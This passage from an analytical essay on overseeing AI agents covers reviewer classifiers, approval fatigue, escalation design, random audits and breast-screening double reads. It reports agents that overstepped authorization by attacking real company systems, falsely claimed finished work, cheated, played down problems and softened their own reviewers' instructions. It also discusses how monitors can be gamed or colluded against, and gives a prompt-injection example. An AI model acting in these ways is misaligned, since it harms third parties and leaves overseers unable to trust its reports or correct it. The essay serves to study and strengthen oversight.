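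Anthropic also found that Claude Code's classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. The classifier is instructed not to block intended hacking exercises, and the internal model's run looked unusually like one. Claude Code brings in the user after twenty denials. If the denials had been evenly spread, the internal model would have reached that limit after about 290 actions, in a run of more than 1,200. A person might therefore have been brought in eventually, but Anthropic doesn't claim that this would have prevented the harm.

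It is unclear whether the models in these incidents were mistaken or misaligned. Google says that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems were real, and doesn't consider its behavior misaligned. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic changed its view after it edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make the signs of a real internet clearer. Given the edited record, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but usually continued unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Supplying a missing fact would correct a reviewer that was merely uninformed, but might not correct one with the same bias as Mythos 5.

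### Reviewers that know and don't object

Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted that authorization and whether it extended to a real company's system, it conceded every time that the authorization did not. The model had the knowledge it needed, but in reruns it raised the question of ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

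Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes the same pattern in ordinary technical work. It is one researcher's account of using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long and difficult tasks. The agents often claimed to have finished work they hadn't, played down problems and sometimes cheated. In one case, several agents worked in parallel on raising a score, and one cheated blatantly. Another agent merged their work and described the differences without clearly flagging the cheat. When the researcher asked about it, the agent immediately said that there was cheating.

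Separate copies of the model worked reasonably well as reviewers in straightforward cases, especially when the researcher told them not to trust existing descriptions of the work. But they were much more likely to miss cheating if their instructions didn't say what kind to look for. Even with those instructions, they were sometimes convinced by misleading write-ups. Runs that cheated also tended to accomplish less while looking better, so a high score from a reviewer could be a bad sign.

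When the working agent launched its own reviewer, it sometimes wrote instructions that led to a softer review. Even a reviewer that is a separate copy isn't independent if the agent under review can influence what it looks for. The obvious precaution is for the system's designer to write the reviewer's instructions and have the reviewer inspect the work before reading the agent's account.

Redwood Research's best guess is that training causes much of this. When a task is hard to check, the grader tends to reward work that looks successful, so the model learns to make its work look successful. A reviewer trained the same way has learned the same habits. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since a reviewer may also miss cheating because it is gullible or not capable enough. The account also covers models that newer ones have replaced, and its author thought the behavior was about 70%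 likely to become much rarer within a year.

Reviewers may also favor work from models like themselves, as Goel and colleagues found when models graded exam answers. Vaughan (2026) cites code-review data in which AI reviewers left fewer comments on code from the same product than on code from a different one, and notes that Codex's reviewer belongs to the same model family as its agent. Fewer comments could mean that the reviewer was lenient or that the code already met its standards. Separating these explanations would require reviewers to judge identical code under different labels and from different sources.

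### Training against the alarm

A developer who has an alarm for bad behavior will be tempted to train the agent until the alarm stops going off. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 ways, and its two reviewers disagree about 90 of them and both miss the other 10. Training that penalizes disagreement might eliminate 81 of the 90, leaving 19 ways in total. That is an improvement, but the reviewers now miss more than half of the remaining ways instead of a tenth. If any of the 10 missed behaviors earns a high reward, training may also make it more common. The number of alarms would fall by 90% in either case, so the developer could easily overestimate how much safer the agent had become.

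Researchers met this problem earlier with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training by predicting what people would prefer. A language model in training tends to find answers that score well because of errors in the reward model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether combining several reward models would prevent this. Reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar answers gave very different scores to the answers that training produced. Training a language model against one reward model could raise its scores from that reward model without raising its scores from another built from the same data.

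Combining reward models reduced the problem, and it helped more when the models had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But all the models shared some errors, such as scoring answers formatted as lists too highly, and the language model learned to exploit those. Disagreement protected only against errors that the reward models did not share.

The experiments by Gorbett and colleagues contain a small example of the same effect. Some of their probes were trained on both statements in each opposing pair, which taught them to answer consistently. The contradiction check found 5% to 77% of the false agreement between these probes, compared with 20% to 98% for probes trained on only one statement from each pair. Training a reviewer to be consistent is sensible, but it removes some of the contradictions that would reveal its errors.

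Keeping some reviewers out of training should help, because training then never rewards the agent for satisfying those reviewers in particular. The finding that one reward model's scores could rise while another's didn't supports this. The held-out reviewers still need to differ from those used in training, since an agent that has learned to exploit an error they share will get past both. Developers can also undo the separation if they keep adjusting the training until the held-out reviewers' flags disappear, because this indirectly trains the agent to satisfy those reviewers too.

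### Whether diverse systems would collude

Reviewers can fail together unintentionally. A more distant worry is that capable systems might deliberately cover for one another. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that people can prevent this by having several systems propose plans and criticize one another's proposals, provided the systems differ in knowledge and purpose. Collusion among such systems would be fragile, in his view, because it requires all of them to cooperate, and any one that gains by exposing the others can end it.

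Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected this kind of scheme in *AGI Ruin* the same year. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems could predict one another's decisions by reasoning about how the others work. They could then cooperate without needing to trust each other, so a group of them would behave like a single agent. Setting them against each other would stop working at about the ability level where people most needed it.

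Much of the dispute is about whether the systems decide independently. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of reporting a bad action. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stay silent is about 3%, and adding reviewers lowers it further. If they all reason their way to the same decision, the chance that all stay silent is 50%, however many reviewers there are. Drexler proposes building systems different enough to decide differently. Yudkowsky would reply that differences in design matter less once each system can work out what the others will do.

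The 2026 incidents don't settle this. Each Anthropic incident involved a single copy of a model, and the company found no attempt to coordinate or hide anything. The OpenAI agents that left notes for one another during a test may have encouraged each other, but doing so is much easier than maintaining a joint deception. Yudkowsky's argument also concerns systems much more capable than the ones in these tests, so the absence of collusion here is only slight evidence against it.

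For current systems, I think shared errors and shared incentives are the more pressing problem, since they keep reviewers from objecting even when the reviewers aren't cooperating with the agent. Some of Drexler's conditions would help with both. A reviewer that comes from a different developer, sees different evidence, and is rewarded for correct objections is less likely to share the agent's mistake and has less to gain from overlooking it. Developers can build such reviewers without first settling what superintelligent systems would do.

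## Whether the person called in can decide well

Calling in a person at the right time helps only if that person then decides well. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, two reviewers disagreed on about 398, of which about 6 were unsafe. Automatically blocking every action they disagreed on would stop all 6, but also about 391 harmless ones. Calling a person improves on this only if they allow most of the harmless actions without allowing the unsafe ones. In Anthropic's study with planted dangerous commands, the testers refused 14% of those commands. People who refused unsafe actions at that rate would stop about one of the 6.

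### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts, nearly all of them harmless, tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, but that figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The planted commands are better evidence, since Anthropic reports that testers refused about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of the decline may be a selection effect, because testers who click without reading probably get through more prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with a classifier.

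People were more careful in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided on actions as they came up still let through 40% of those in which the agent exceeded its task (96 of 238). Among the first 94 participants, rules people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking them each time.

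In a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions, users avoid the prompts altogether by starting with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

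The same people do push back on larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but the rate suggests that people will still read a question about the work itself. Asking only when sub-agents disagree would also mean far fewer questions, although most would still be false alarms.

### Losing the skill to supervise

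A break can cure fatigue but not lost skill. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: operators get less practice as machines do more, yet they have to take over in the rare, difficult cases that need the most skill.

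Mitchell and colleagues add that someone who only approves steps loses track of what the agent is doing. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Training could make this worse, because tired people quickly approve fluent, confident summaries. If the model's developers count those approvals as successes and train on them, the model learns to write summaries that tired people will approve.

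The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence for lasting skill loss comes from other uses of AI and automation, or from people's own reports. In one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity, but writing essays is very different from reviewing an agent's commands. Critics might also expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent asks for permission partway through a plan. That is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

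Escalating only disagreements would interrupt the person less often, which reduces fatigue, but it would also give them less practice and show them mostly hard cases. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, and giving those who miss one a break or retraining. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse.

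A skilled person still needs to see what happened. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, list four requirements: knowledge of what the system can do, a view of its actions, control over how it works, and a way to intervene in time. In the products they studied, developers mostly provided ways to intervene and neglected knowledge and observation. They cite a test in which five agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words.

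Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory where an agent compared how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to stand in for the whole group, when it should have averaged the data for each fly and then for the group. By luck, its result was close enough to the correct one to pass, and the researchers discovered the error only by reviewing its steps. A second agent that did the analysis properly would have got a similar result, so comparing the two would probably not have revealed the error. These case studies illustrate how oversight fails, but they don't measure how often it does.

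### Helping without knowing the answer

The position paper *Human Don’t need to Know the Answer to Help*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, is more optimistic. In its method, several language models discuss a problem, and a person steps in only where the models disagree. A model summarizes the dispute as a choice between two options, and the person picks one by intuition. The paper reports that even people without expertise steered the models toward more accurate answers.

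In the earlier example, two models are each right 90% of the time and split on 18% of questions. A person who picks the right side of a split only 60% of the time would raise the system's accuracy from 90% to 91.8%.

With a third model of the same quality, letting the same person settle every split lowers overall accuracy to 89.1%, compared with 97.2% from following the majority. When the three models split, the majority is right 90% of the time. Whether the person's intuition helps depends on how good the system's own choice would have been in the cases that reach them.

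In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help did worse than the model alone, which is a reason for caution about using people more widely. Those who didn't see arguments for both answers were more confident in the model's answers and usually deferred to it. But the participants answered every question, not only those on which models disagreed.

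The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which people improved after hearing both sides, is closer to an escalated dispute. People who were less confident beforehand seemed to gain more, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In tests with panels of judges, discussion made diverse panels more accurate but panels of similar judges less accurate. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence worked best. An operator who escalates a serious case to several people should therefore choose people with different backgrounds and record how sure each one is.

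Intuition may be a worse guide to safety than to exam questions. Because so few of the 398 splits are unsafe, a person who feels that every split is safe will be right 98% of the time but miss every unsafe one.

### Two radiologists and a mammogram

Breast cancer screening uses a mature version of the disagreement rule. In Norway, two radiologists separately score each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a score of 2 or higher, they discuss whether to call the woman back for tests, and they consult a third radiologist if they can't agree. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analyzed the results for 487,118 women:

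| Radiologists' scores | Women | Called back | Cancers found | Cancers found per 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 2 or higher | 14,204 | 10,970 | 2,327 | 16.4 |
| Split | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 | 1.9 |
| Both 1 | 437,096 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splits made up 7.4% of screenings and led to the detection of 697 cancers, 23% of all those that screening found. A single radiologist would have missed about half of those 697. About 1.9 of every 100 splits led to a cancer diagnosis, which is close to the 1.6% of splits that were unsafe in the example of the two AI reviewers. A rule with such low precision can therefore still be worthwhile when the harm is serious and experts make the decision.

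The radiologists discussed the cases they disagreed on and dismissed three-quarters of them. Of the 27,008 women in these cases, 340 had a breast cancer diagnosis within two years. Some of those cancers were probably new or invisible at the first screening. Still, women whose cases were dismissed after discussion had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer appearing before their next screening, compared with women both radiologists had cleared from the start. An overruled objection can be informative, so an AI system should keep a record of it.

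Both radiologists had cleared 735 of the 911 women whose cancers appeared between screenings. Most of these clearances were probably not reading errors. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which only 20% to 25% of such cancers were visible on the earlier images to people who knew the outcome. If that range applies to the 735, both radiologists overlooked roughly 150 to 180 visible cancers. If their misses were independent, I estimate that both would have overlooked only about 50, because each radiologist missed about 13% of the cancers the other flagged. Hindsight makes a tumor easier to see, so the true difference may be smaller.

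The rates differ widely between programs. In *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography*, Batohi, Rahim and colleagues (2013) found that only 57 of 670 cancers (8.5%) in a London program came from splits. In *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, Robinson and Johnston (2024) reported that 815 splits at another British unit led to 312 women being called back and 40 cancers being found. This rate of about one cancer for every 20 splits is more than twice the Norwegian rate.

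An AI system can also serve as one of the two readers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centers, with pairs of human readers arbitrating. At the center that arbitrated only cases on which the two readers disagreed, replacing the second human reader with AI raised the share of cases needing arbitration from 3.9% to 9.4%. The AI still reduced total reading time by about 40% across both centers, assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found 46% fewer initial readings and 60% more arbitration readings.

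The arbitrators removed most of the false alarms, but also many of the AI's correct ones. Without arbitration, the screening program would have called back 11.8% of women without cancer instead of 3.2%. But of 136 cancers that later appeared between screenings, the first human reader or the AI had flagged 44, and only 12 remained flagged after arbitration. Across all types of cancer, arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI alarms. They often had a reason to do so, since the AI had pointed to the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had marked the tumor's position. The final results were no worse than with two human readers, but Warren and colleagues think better explanations from the AI could help arbitrators accept more of its correct alarms.

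I expect the same trade-off with coding agents. The person called in will dismiss many false alarms and some true ones, especially when a reviewer can't show where the problem is. But coding differs from screening in several ways. The Norwegian radiologists typically read about 3,000 mammograms a year each, while a developer may rarely have judged a change like the one in front of them. An attacker may also design a change to fool every reviewer, which has no parallel in screening. And a national cancer registry eventually reveals many of the cancers that both readers missed, whereas an operator has to set up some way to find unsafe actions that every reviewer approved. The developer does have one advantage, which is that they know what they meant when they asked for a clean-up.

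### What an escalation should contain

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what to show the person called in. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the request doesn't show that the file contains raw invoice data.

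Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats:

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 |
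| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organizing it around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, this format lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either format. The stated consequence must also be correct, and in a separate test the software that works it out detected 89% of 120 violations.

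A person who judged the 398 splits with the accuracy measured for the best format would stop about 5 of the 6 unsafe actions and refuse about 55 harmless ones. That is far better than blocking all 391 harmless actions, but 11 in 12 refusals would still be mistakes. Real performance might be worse, because people who rarely see an unsafe request have less reason to be suspicious.

For the branch deletion, a useful escalation might look like this, with made-up details:

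| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| User's instruction | "Clean up old branches" |
| Exact action | Permanently delete 14 branches from the company's server |
| Point in dispute | Does the request cover the server or only the user's own machine? |
| Evidence for approving | The user asked for a clean-up, and 11 of the branches are over a year old |
| Evidence for objecting | The user never mentioned the server, and three branches contain work from this morning |
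| Cost of delay | None, because the agent can continue with other work |

Telling the user what the sub-agents disagree about turns a vague request for approval into a question the user can answer in seconds. Telling them what a delay would hold up matters too, because someone who thinks the whole project is waiting has a reason to hurry. If waiting would do no harm, the user can check with the colleague who was working on those branches that morning.

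The escalation should probably not show how many reviewers took each side until the person has decided. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see an AI's recommendation, because people are more likely to agree with a recommendation they see first. The fault message on the Airbus A321 misled the crew in this way.

### Random checks of unanimous approvals

No escalation, however well written, covers an unsafe action that every reviewer approved. To estimate how common these actions are, the operator has to check a random sample of unanimous approvals. If a share s of them is unsafe, the chance that n random checks include at least one unsafe action is

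$$1-(1-s)^n$$

If 1 in 1,000 unanimous approvals is unsafe, 3,000 checks give 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Rarer failures require many more checks:

| Unsafe share of unanimous approvals | Chance that 3,000 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Nearly 100% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 3,600 | 57% | 10,800 |
| 1 in 12,000 | 22% | 36,000 |

The last two rows use the rates from the earlier examples of two reviewers with correlated and independent errors. An operator who finds nothing unsafe in 3,000 checks can be about 95% confident that the rate of unsafe actions is below 1 in 1,000. A million unanimous approvals could still include almost 1,000 unsafe actions.

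The calculation assumes that the person checking always recognizes an unsafe action. If they recognize 76% of them, as participants did with the best format in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the chance of finding at least one unsafe action falls from 95% to 90%. If they recognize 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance is about one in three. At 33 seconds each, 3,000 checks would take nearly 28 hours, so the operator should divide them among several people and spread them over time.

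Checking a larger share of the irreversible actions finds unsafe approvals with fewer checks. Suppose that irreversible actions make up 5% of unanimous approvals but half of the unsafe ones. If 1 in 1,000 approvals is unsafe overall, 1 in 100 irreversible approvals is unsafe, and checking 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that is unsafe. The operator still has to sample the remaining approvals, which contain the other half of the unsafe ones.

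The operator should also mix a few planted unsafe actions into the sample. If the people checking the sample miss most of those, their failure to find other problems is only weak evidence that the actions the reviewers approved were safe.
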